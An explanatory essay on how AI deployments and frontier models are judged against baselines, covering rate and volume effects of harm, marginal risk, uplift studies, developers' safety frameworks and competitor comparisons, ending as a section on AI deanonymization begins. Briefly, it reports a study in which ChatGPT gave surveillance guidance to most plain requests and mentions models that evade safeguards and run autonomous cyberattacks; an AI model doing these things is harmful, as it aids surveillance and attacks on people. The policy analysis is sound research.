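# Judging AI deployments when the alternative is no analysis at all

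## What changes when the alternative is no analysis

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means comparing it with a baseline, such as an older system, the people who do the job now, or the world without the system. For most uses of AI the baseline is people, and the question is whether the system does their task as well or as safely as they did. But organisations now also run AI systems over messages, recordings and records that nobody would have reviewed, because paying someone to do it would have cost more than it was worth.

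Suppose an insurer replaces ten employees who read suspicious claims with an AI system that reads the same claims and passes the doubtful ones to an investigator. It is fairly easy to judge whether this is an improvement by checking whether the system misses less fraud than the employees did and casts suspicion on fewer honest customers. Now suppose the insurer also has fifteen years of recorded phone calls, kept in case of a dispute, and nobody has listened to more than a handful. It runs the system over all of them to find remarks that don't match what customers wrote on their forms. There is no earlier error rate to compare the system against, and the calls neither harmed nor helped customers while they sat in storage.

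The natural choice for the claims is a human baseline, a comparison with people doing the same task, usually item by item. For the recorded calls, it is a no-analysis baseline, a comparison with what happens when nobody does the task.

Most AI testing uses human baselines. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) describes the prevailing approach as trying to beat people at discrete tasks, from tests of language understanding to Go and StarCraft. The paper objects to the emphasis on replacing people, but the word "discrete" matters more here, because such tests score how well a system handles each item and don't account for how many items someone will later give it.

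Outside AI, comparison with doing nothing is routine. US federal agencies follow a document called Circular A-4 when they estimate the costs and benefits of a regulation. Hay and Xie (2023) compared its 2003 text with a proposed revision and found that both encourage a "no-action" baseline, which is a forecast of the world without the regulation. (The government adopted a revision in 2023 and returned to the 2003 text in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.) Conditions in that forecast may differ from last year's. Likewise, without the AI system, the insurer might have hired two people to sample the calls, or bought software that searches for keywords. Anyone who uses a no-analysis baseline assumes that the insurer would have done nothing of the kind, and that assumption could be wrong.

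In One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard*, Ethan Mollick proposes a related test, which asks whether the best available AI would solve a problem better than the best human who is actually able to help. This is fairer than comparing the AI with an ideal expert whom the person could never have consulted. When no human can help, the AI only has to be better than nothing. That is easy when someone wants advice at three in the morning and has nobody to ask. It is harder for the customer whose old phone calls the insurer is searching, because that customer was perfectly well off with no analysis.

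### Why cost decides what people look at

Most records go unread because reading them takes more time or money than the reader thinks it is worth. In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger base a theory of privacy on this. They use "obscurity" for the protection people have when information is hard to find or understand. Their central claim is that this difficulty deters everyone except those who think the information is worth the effort and expense. Obscurity lowers the chance that someone will get the information, since most idly curious people won't bother, but it doesn't stop a determined investigator with a budget.

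Lawyers and archivists use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people have when information about them exists but is too hard to find or combine. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry on *practical obscurity* gives the example of court files. These were always public, but readers had to travel to the courthouse and use whatever index the clerks had made, so only persistent people with resources saw them. The US Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest of this kind in 1989.

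The cost of finding information fell before the cost of understanding it. In his December 2023 essay *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier illustrates the difference with a private detective, who reports where a person went, whom they met and what they bought if hired for surveillance, but what the person said if hired to spy. Phones, payment cards and apps made the first kind of report cheap to produce for everyone at once. They helped much less with the second, because someone still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Schneier argues that this need for labour had always kept spying small, and that systems able to summarise an hour of talk or sort millions of conversations by topic remove that need. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026), a law-journal version of the essay, keeps the argument and adds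 legal scholarship on how the cost of labour historically limited what states could watch.

By 2026, there was a concrete example of the forecast in video surveillance. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) relays *Financial Times* reporting on tools that let intelligence officers search huge streams of footage in ordinary language. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while the new ones let an officer search for two men handing over a bag or a vehicle with a recent coat of paint. Cities had been recording such footage for years, but no police force could have hired enough people to watch it. Writers at Just Security likewise argue that language models would expand what the government can do with communications that US intelligence agencies already hold.

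Practical obscurity existed largely because paying people to review records was expensive. Nobody had to forbid insurers from listening to every call they had recorded, because no insurer could afford the staff to do it.

### The arithmetic

Let N be the number of items analysed and h the average harm per item, with a subscript 0 for the situation before the AI system and 1 for the situation after. Total harm goes from N₀h₀ to N₁h₁, and the change divides into two parts:

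N₁h₁ − N₀h₀ = N₀(h₁ − h₀) + (N₁ − N₀)h₁

The rate effect, N₀(h₁ − h₀), is the change in harm on the amount of work people were already doing. It is negative (an improvement) when the system does less harm per item than they did. The volume effect, (N₁ − N₀)h₁, is the harm from the additional items. It is positive if the system analyses more items than people did and does any harm at all.

Total harm falls only if the harm per item shrinks by a larger factor than the number of items grows (h₁/h₀ < N₀/N₁). A system that reads ten times as many items as people did must cut the harm per item to a tenth just to keep total harm the same. If it only halves the harm per item, total harm becomes five times as large.

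An item-by-item comparison with people estimates h₁ − h₀, which gives the sign of the rate effect and, multiplied by N₀, its size. It doesn't measure N₁. When N₀ is zero, the rate effect vanishes and the whole of the harm is N₁h₁. (One could also split the total as N₁(h₁ − h₀) + (N₁ − N₀)h₀, but that requires a value for h₀, which doesn't exist if nobody ever did the task.) The insurer could still pay people to listen to 500 of its phone calls and check whether the system makes fewer mistakes than they do. Even if the result were accurate, it would estimate h₁ − h₀, which the formula multiplies by zero.

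Benefits divide in the same way. If b is the average benefit per item, the change in total benefit is N₀(b₁ − b₀) + (N₁ − N₀)b₁. With no earlier analysis, every fraud the system uncovers counts as a gain and every false accusation counts as a loss. The no-analysis baseline is therefore not inherently biased against AI, because it includes the full benefit as well as the full harm. A human baseline would have shown only a small difference in each. These totals don't show who benefits and who is harmed. In the insurer's case, the company benefits from the frauds it finds, but honest customers bear the false accusations.

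A small trial may not reveal h₁, because h₁ is the average harm at the volume N₁. Schneier argues that people who know they are constantly watched conform and censor themselves. If so, the coverage itself causes part of the harm, which falls on people about whom the system made no mistake, and a trial on 500 calls would not show that part.

### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agency is searching for fraud in files that each concern one person. The base rate is the share of examined files that are fraudulent. Recall is the share of fraudulent files that the search flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent files that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that are fraudulent.

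Staff at the agency check 1,000 files they chose because something looked suspicious. Of these, 100 are true cases, a base rate of 10%. The staff correctly flag 90 of the true cases (90%) and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900 files (5%), for a precision of 67%.

The agency then has an AI system check 1,000,000 files without selecting them first. Of these, 1,000 are true cases, a base rate of 0.1%. The system also finds 90% of the true cases, and it wrongly flags only 2% of the other 999,000 files. This produces 900 correct flags and 19,980 wrong ones, a precision of about 4%.

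The system does better than the human baseline, with the same recall as the staff and less than half their false positive rate. But it wrongly flags 19,980 people, while the staff wrongly flagged 45. If the harm is the number of wrong flags, h₀ is 0.045 per file and h₁ is about 0.020. The rate effect is then a reduction of 25 wrong flags, and the volume effect is an increase of 19,960.

The agency's new practice differs from its old one in both the number of files and the reason for looking at them. Two more cases, also invented, separate these differences.

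| Who checks what | True cases | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 1,000 suspicious files | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| AI, the same 1,000 files | 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| AI, 1,000,000 equally suspicious files | 100,000 | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |
| AI, 1,000,000 unselected files | 1,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |

If the system had only taken over the staff's 1,000 files, it would have been better in every respect that matters here. Reviewing a thousand times as many equally suspicious files raises the number of wrong flags from 18 to 18,000 and leaves precision unchanged. If the files are then no longer selected on prior suspicion, fewer than 2,000 wrong flags are added, but 99% of the correct ones disappear and precision collapses. The higher volume therefore accounts for nearly all of the people wrongly flagged, while the loss of prior suspicion explains why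 a flag is now such weak evidence.

The staff's suspicion was a form of analysis. They chose files because of a tip or a figure that didn't add up, so true cases were a hundred times as common among the files they opened as among all files. Searching every file loses that advantage, which is hard to make up for with a lower false positive rate. To match the staff's precision of 67% on the million files, the system could wrongly flag no more than 450 people, or about one innocent file in 2,200, whereas the staff wrongly flagged one in 20.

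Schneier notes that mass surveillance lets the watcher search without knowing in advance whom to look for, and expects AI to extend this to the content of conversations, for example by finding everyone who is plotting a crime. In terms of the example, that is a search at the base rate of the whole population. Schneier addresses mistakes briefly, saying that the tools miss things and get others wrong, but so do humans, and that the tools can be copied by the millions. This compares the tools to a human baseline while also raising N. Together, these points are more alarming than Schneier's treatment of error suggests, because the agency's problem is a humanlike error rate copied a million times.

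The harm from a wrong flag depends on what follows it. If an experienced investigator looks at each flag and quietly closes the innocent files, the harm is mostly the investigator's lost time. But the system raises 20,880 flags, about 21 times the number of files the staff used to read, and the agency already couldn't afford to read more. It will be tempted to skip the check and send out letters. The system does find 810 additional frauds, with about 25 additional wrong flags for each. That could be an excellent trade-off when screening for a treatable cancer with a harmless second test, but it probably isn't when accusing people of fraud.

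### Scale and novelty

Counting harms leaves open what one unit of harm is. In *AI and problems of scale* (April 2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that "a change in scale can itself be a change in principle". He starts from a 1930s detective story in which Inspector Maigret has the Paris telephone exchange hold a call so that he can listen in. People accept the police listening to one call at a time with a warrant, but not to all calls all the time, although each act of listening is the same. Similarly, a "Wanted" poster on the dashboard of a patrol car bothers nobody, but a car with cameras that check every face within a hundred yards against a national list of warrants seems different.

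In the notation above, Evans claims that h increases with N. The millionth intercepted call does more harm than the first, because by then the listener can reconstruct whole lives and nobody can count on going unheard. A large enough N produces a large total harm even if h is constant, but if Evans is right, the total grows faster than N.

Evans also cautions that some things cause discomfort only because they are unfamiliar, and that this discomfort fades. When databases spread in the 1960s and 1970s, people wrote alarmed books about them. Some of the arguments were correct and still apply, but some of the alarm was panic. Cameras that read licence plates are now widespread, and hardly anyone has noticed. A newly cheap kind of analysis may turn out to be a real wrong, a slightly worse version of something people already put up with, or something they decide not to mind. Evans thinks no analytic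 process will determine which, because the question is political and cultural. The French have national identity cards and do not worry about them, while many people in Britain regard the very idea as an attack on civil liberties.

This is a fair warning against treating every volume effect as a harm. If people stop minding that software reads their licence plates, the value of h for a correctly read plate may fall to nearly nothing, and the volume no longer matters much. But a person whom an agency falsely accuses of fraud is no better off because society has grown used to the software. Evans also treats error separately, observing that each wave of automation has brought new ways to get things wrong at scale, and gives the example of the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to the prosecution of innocent people. Part of Evans's remedy is to make sure everyone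 knows that the computer can be wrong. With a precision of 4%, that would mean telling investigators to expect each flag to be a mistake.

### How much of what AI does is new work

All this matters mainly if AI systems do a lot of work that people weren't already doing, and the most direct evidence that they do comes from a company that makes them. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, its AI model (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. They mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, and exploratory experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. A separate analysis of usage records classed 8.6% of tasks in the company's coding tool as fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that engineers would usually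 have left alone.

The 27% comes from Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which asked what share of the work was such that "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't". That is close to a definition of the no-analysis baseline. The answers are rough, though. Respondents chose among bands 20 points wide, and the lowest ran from 0 to 20%, so nobody could report exactly none. They also worked for the company whose product they were rating, and their answers were not anonymous. The figure is good evidence that heavy users have a sizeable share of such work, but it tells us little about the share among anyone else.

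Later surveys are larger, but their questions are less precise. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) drew on interviews with 80,508 users. Among those who mentioned an effect on their productivity, 48% described a wider scope, meaning they could do new things, and 40% described greater speed. In a further survey linked to the usage data of about 9,700 people, Anthropic (2026) found that 82% reported gains in scope and 86% in speed. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), a survey of 20,000 knowledge workers who use AI, 58% said they produce work they couldn't have produced a year earlier. Both companies sell AI tools and surveyed people who already use them.

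AI also lets people do work that is new to them but that others could already do. A landscaper in Anthropic's interviews was using AI to build a music application, which the landscaper could not have done before but a programmer could have done for a fee. The application counts as a task with no human predecessor only if nobody would have paid that fee. Scope figures combine work that is new only to the worker with work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they overstate the share of AI work for which no analysis is the right baseline.

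The best samples come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which worked with the polling firm Ipsos to recruit respondents at random from US addresses. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports on employed people who use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. In March 2026, 27% of them said AI had replaced some of their existing tasks, and 21% said they had started doing new tasks because of it. Nearly half of those doing new tasks said AI had not replaced any of their old ones. A second Epoch AI poll, in July, asked about replacement more narrowly. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of employed adults said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. For those tasks, an evaluator can look up the error rate of the person who used to do them.

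## How AI developers choose a baseline for safety evaluations

A company about to release an AI model has a harder job than the insurer, which knows what its system will do and whose calls it will process. The developer has to judge a model that millions of people may use for purposes nobody can list in advance, and a few of those people will want to do harm. Most large developers therefore ask how much worse the model could make things than they already are.

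### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds over a stated baseline, while absolute risk is the total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report that the companies building the most capable models increasingly assess marginal risk. Their policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, calls this sensible in general but objects to one version of it.

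The main argument for using marginal risk is that it excludes harm that would have happened without the model. Suppose a student asks a chatbot how to make a poison, and the chatbot repeats information available in any university library. If the student would otherwise have gone to the library, the chatbot has added no danger, and spending months training it to refuse would not make anyone safer.

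Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. But researchers can test whether a model doubles the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure, even if nobody knows how many novices have ever wanted to build a weapon. European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

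The brief gives four examples of baselines for AI: human performance on specific tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. None of these is explicitly a world in which nobody does the task, but an early enough date can serve the same purpose. For the insurer, 2021 would be early enough, because nobody was listening to its recorded calls then.

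### How an uplift study works

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Researchers measure it with a design also used in drug trials, randomly assigning participants to two groups that attempt the same task. One group has access to the AI model, while the control group uses an alternative such as ordinary web search. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in results is probably due to the model and not to the participants' abilities.

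Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them in mid-2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised. Six dealt with biology or biological risk, and seven tried in some way to assess the worst misuse a model might enable. The median study had 110 participants, the smallest fewer than 20, and the largest nearly 5,000.

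In a study like this, the researchers give each participant or team a set task and a time limit, and they decide how many people attempt it. They can therefore estimate how much the model improves an attempt, but not how many more attempts people would make if they had the model at home. In the rate and volume formula, an uplift study helps to estimate h₁ but not N₁.

That limitation is reasonable when the danger is a biological weapon, because a single success could kill an enormous number of people, so the chance that one attempt succeeds matters a lot. It is a much worse limitation when the harm consists of many small injuries, because the number of attempts may account for most of the harm.

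Many of the practitioners' other worries were about the comparison group. Some studies let the control group use only the internet, while others provide human experts or alternative software, and the measured uplift for the same model changes with that choice. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants. Control participants can also cheat by opening a chatbot on their phones, whereas control patients in a drug trial would struggle to obtain the experimental drug.

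The human baseline also depends on whom researchers can recruit. One interviewee used law students in a study of legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers who study misuse can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals who lack an attacker's motives. These substitutes may be better or worse at the task than the people they stand in for.

Another interviewee complained that people confuse how much a model helps its users today with how much it will help them after a few years of practice. The interviewee also warned that a study has to pick one route to a harm, and that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Both warnings also apply to the volume of material analyzed, since people who have had a tool for a few years may use it on material that no experimenter thought to include.

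Companies often release a new product to some customers before others, and one proposal in the interviews is to use these staggered releases for research. If the order has nothing to do with customers' skill or motivation, researchers can compare the early customers with those still waiting. Paskov and colleagues present this as a cheaper way to study realistic use. Because customers decide for themselves what to do with the product, researchers could also estimate new volume by counting how many more records the early customers process than those still waiting. A laboratory study can't provide that estimate.

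### Uplift as a core safety metric

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make harmful uplift a standard measure of safety. They object that most current tests assess a model's output in isolation. In red teaming, for example, testers try to provoke a model into producing something dangerous and stop when they succeed. This doesn't show whether a person could have used the output, or whether a web search would have worked just as well.

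They recommend testing people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. Their metric is a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

An uplift of 1 means the AI made no difference, and an uplift of 5 means people did five times as well with it. One suggestion is to make studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold one, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

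If people can't do the task at all without AI, the ratio's denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. Their example is someone who knows nothing about gene synthesis and asks for instructions to make polio virus.

Most work that people weren't doing before wouldn't trigger the flag, because the flag concerns what people are able to do. The insurer's difficulty was cost, since any of its clerks could listen to a recorded call and compare it with a form. On a single call, a clerk might do this as well as the AI system, which would put U at about 1.

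The ratio can still reflect the change if researchers choose the right measure of performance. The paper allows several, including accuracy, quality and items processed per minute. If a clerk gets through 20 calls a day alone and 20,000 with the system, U is 1,000 by speed, although it may be 1 by accuracy. The same deployment therefore looks either trivial or alarming depending on which measure researchers choose before the study begins. The figure of 1,000 describes only capacity. Whether the insurer would use that capacity depends on what the calls are worth to it.

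### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Developers also have to decide whether the baseline includes other AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they refer to. Its main concern is a drift towards post-AI baselines, under which every model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

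Suppose each generation of models raises a certain risk by 20% over the previous one. Compared with its predecessor, the tenth generation looks as safe as the first did, but the risk is now about six times what it was before any of these models existed (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

The effect is more abrupt for work that nobody did before. Once one vendor sells software that analyzes every recorded call, a post-AI baseline includes that software. A second vendor can then compare its product with the first and find that it adds almost nothing. After a single product launch, the comparison no longer includes the situation in which nobody analyzed the calls.

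Company policies mix fixed historical baselines with assessments of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns how much a model helps novices with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. For a model's ability to speed up AI research, the baseline is the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. A separate clause lets the company take account of what other developers have released since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons partly by what a team would otherwise need, and a footnote gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as choosing between static historical standards and marginal risk.

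A comparison with a fixed date becomes less realistic every year. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to culture a pathogen, and nobody can recall it, then an evaluator who compares a new model with 2021 blames its developer for harm that would happen anyway. Measuring marginal risk was supposed to prevent this mistake. A developer could still report both baselines, using the post-AI one to estimate what withholding this model would achieve and the pre-AI one to estimate how much the whole industry has changed the risk.

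### Comparisons with competitors

Some developers make their safeguards depend on those of their rivals. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Such provisions could allow a company to weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

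Developers' clauses on baselines vary a lot. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did and judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Microsoft and Amazon refer more loosely to what a model adds to existing tools.

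The reasoning behind these clauses is the same as in the library example. If a terrorist can use a competitor's model, a company's strict safeguards on its own model may protect nobody. But this argument requires the company to know how capable the other model is and how well its safeguards work, which companies have trouble establishing even for their own models. It also requires the terrorist to know about the more dangerous model, to be able to switch to it easily, and to gain nothing from using both. According to the brief, the first two of these three conditions are questionable and the last is unlikely to hold.

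The argument is weaker still for accidents. Suppose two competing companies' models each contribute to a mental health crisis in one of every 100,000 users. If each model has 50 million users of its own, each contributes to 500 crises. The company that released its model second could compare it with the first and find no difference in the harm per user, even though its release added 500 crises to the total. The GovAI brief makes the general point that accident risks are likely to grow with the number of people exposed, and comparing two models' rates of harm can't reveal that growth.

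Williams and colleagues also offer an analogy from the law. A worker dies of cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even if that owner had taken precautions. Some courts would hold them all liable anyway. Under a strict marginal analysis, nobody would be responsible for the death, because no single mine made the difference.

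Anthropic has since replaced the clause that the brief describes. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in 2026 on the grounds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. The current version, from July 2026, commits Anthropic to acknowledging when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. When the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the risk report.

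According to the GovAI brief, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with openly available ones when they assess security risks. It is less clear whether they may do so for safety risks.

### An existing process as the baseline

Organisations that deploy AI face the same choice on a smaller scale. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a method for an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system. They work at Data61, part of CSIRO, the Australian national science agency. Their formula is a subtraction:

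marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the baseline

Each risk has separate entries for reliability, fairness, privacy, security and cost, among others. A positive difference in any entry means the new system adds risk of that kind.

The method is for situations where nobody knows the right answers. When a committee rejects a grant application, for instance, it never finds out what the project would have achieved. Instead of measuring correctness, Chen and colleagues therefore check whether a system gives the same score when it reads a document ten times, whether paraphrasing the document changes the score, and how often the system agrees with human reviewers.

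At one organisation, two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if the totals differ too much. A trial there looked at replacing one of the reviewers with a language model. The model scored consistently from one reading to the next, but it agreed with the human reviewers less than they generally agreed with each other. It also showed signs of slightly favouring large vendors.

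The comparison assumes that the existing human process carries a tolerable level of risk. Chen and colleagues state this assumption openly and don't claim that anyone has shown it to be true. People usually accept such a process because it has caused no major failure, or because nothing better is available. That may be good enough for reviewing applications, since the organisation has relied on its reviewers for years and applicants have had time to complain.

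If nobody did the work before, no existing process could have earned this acceptance. The framework lists "no system" as a possible baseline, along with human-only work and an earlier system, but the case study doesn't use it. With this baseline, the insurer's recorded calls would have no human reviewers to compare the system with, and much of the method depends on that comparison. The system's self-consistency could still be measured, but a high score might only mean that it wrongly accuses the same customer every time.

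Subtracting the baseline also doesn't simplify the estimate for harms that come from the analysis itself. Without analysis, no customers are falsely accused because of an old phone call. The marginal risk of false accusation is therefore the whole risk of the new system, which is the absolute quantity that the method was designed to avoid estimating. Other entries on the list do have a nonzero baseline. For example, undetected fraud cost the insurer money before anyone searched the calls.

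### A model that includes volume

Some safety researchers do put volume into their calculations. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to express different companies' danger thresholds in a common unit. This is difficult because the thresholds differ in kind. OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes "additional expected harm at severe scale". The paper's common unit is expected harm per year, which for each type of attack is:

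expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The last two factors together are the harm per attempt, so this is the rate and volume formula with h split in two. Anterola and colleagues find the harm that AI adds by subtracting the total without AI from the total with AI.

One analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. It covers a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026 and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. No model released before 2026 had completed it. The analysis's central estimate is that such a model would add about $68 billion of harm a year if the public could use it freely. About 73% of that would come from cheap, common attacks such as phishing.

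These numbers are rough. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the authors chose most of the other inputs as illustrations. They describe the large share from common attacks as a result of their modelling choices, not an independent finding. They also leave out AI's benefits to defenders. The claim they are prepared to defend is that unrestricted public access would exceed a reference level of $1 billion a year across the whole range of the starting estimate.

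Even so, unlike an uplift study, the model can account for how a modest improvement in many minor attacks can add up to more harm than a large improvement in a few sophisticated ones. It also includes access as part of the risk. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would produce, for example by vetting customers and monitoring their use. Such restrictions could reduce N without changing the AI's abilities.

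The model's weak point is that it calculates additional attempts as a fraction of the attempts that already take place. If criminals make a million attempts of some kind each year and AI adds 10%, there are 100,000 more. But if they make no attempts of another kind, because the labour would cost more than they could steal, the result is zero no matter how capable the AI is or how much damage a success would do.

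Anterola and colleagues concede that if AI systems operate autonomously at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on what AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are. The model would then underestimate attack volume. They mention this briefly, as one of several limitations.

This is the most important limitation for tasks that people did not do before. Estimating the future number of attacks from the present number makes sense as long as people do the work, since there are only so many attackers and each has limited hours. The same shortage of labour kept the insurer's calls private. If software can carry out an attack from start to finish, an estimate based on the current number of attempts will be least accurate for attacks that previously took too much labour to be worthwhile.

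Six weeks after the paper's date, the condition it describes was closer to being met. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company's Astra model can, given suitable tools and access, find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing the individual steps. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. This is evidence of the model's capability and doesn't show that the number of attacks has risen, which the safeguards are meant to prevent.

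### Which harms the frameworks cover

A developer's choice of baseline matters only for the harms it decides to assess. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A second list contains subjects for further research, such as nuclear threats and models that evade safeguards. Mass surveillance and profiling are on neither list. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

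OpenAI requires a risk to meet five criteria before it becomes a tracked category, and one of them is close to a no-analysis baseline. The risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. This includes bringing it about "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A government in 2021 could have paid analysts to profile a few thousand of its critics, but not to read everything that 50 million people wrote online. Profiling on that scale would therefore plausibly count as net new, even though each individual profile was possible before.

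Mass profiling would more likely fail the severity criterion. OpenAI requires a plausible route to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Loss of privacy meets neither threshold, although profiles might help a violent government choose its victims. OpenAI has excluded a harm of this type before. It removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria, and said that many of persuasion's risks needed society-wide solutions.

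Anthropic has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None concerns surveillance. The policy that sets them covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons, and they describe cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research as the categories that the main companies track.

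Such short lists can be defended, because a framework that covered every possible harm might distract a company from the few that could kill thousands of people. OpenAI gives a similar reason for setting its severity threshold so high. Developers do consider volume for some harms. One of OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds covers models that remove bottlenecks to "scaling cyber operations", and the company worries that such models would increase the number of existing attacks. It applies this reasoning to hacking, where the damage can reach its severity threshold, but has no equivalent for reading people's messages.

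That leaves surveillance mostly to usage policies and model refusals. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that ChatGPT gave substantive surveillance guidance in response to 33 of 55 plain requests. Better refusals would help with requests that are objectionable in themselves, such as one to design a hidden listening device. They would do little about the insurer, whose system receives a transcript and a form and is told to note any differences. A model has no good reason to refuse that request once. The concern is repeating it for every call of the past fifteen years. A tester who tries one request at a time will never find this problem, and would instead have to run the harmless request over a large collection of records and examine what someone could do with the combined results.

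### Absolute thresholds

A developer can avoid arguing about baselines by setting a limit on total harm. It would then have to stop when the risk from its model exceeded a fixed level, regardless of what people, older tools or competitors could do. Small increases couldn't accumulate unnoticed, because each assessment would count all of the risk, not only the latest addition. Anthropic made a commitment of this kind and later abandoned it.

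The usual objection to absolute thresholds is that nobody can estimate the total risk well enough. Chen and colleagues call such thresholds ideal in theory but rarely workable. The work of Anterola and colleagues supports this. Their figure for the present cost of cybercrime could be wrong by a factor of two in one direction and five in the other. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to propose a number, and did not estimate the frequency of attacks or the harm from a successful one.

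This answer is convincing for catastrophes, which are so rare that there is little to count, but much less so for harms that come from volume, which happen all the time. The fraud agency in the invented example flagged 20,880 people, of whom 900 had committed fraud. If it had picked 300 of those flags at random and investigated them properly, it would have found about 13 genuine cases. It could then have concluded, without a human baseline or a theory of rare events, that it was about to accuse thousands of innocent people.

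However, existing absolute thresholds are badly suited to such harms. California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues note that most of the harm in their estimate comes from events far too small to qualify. The agency's 19,980 false accusations would likewise count as separate incidents, each well below the threshold.

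## Identifying pseudonymous people online for a few dollars each

Exposing the person behind a username will never meet a threshold written for catastrophes, but that person can lose a job or a marriage. Millions of people discuss their illnesses, employers and families online, assuming nobody will connect their accounts with their names. Skilled people could always make that connection but very rarely did. Between 2023 and late 2026, several research teams measured how well AI systems do this, and some also measured the price.

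### Why pseudonyms used to work

A few ordinary facts can identify most people. Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together identify 87% of the US population, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later took film ratings that Netflix had published without names and matched them to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

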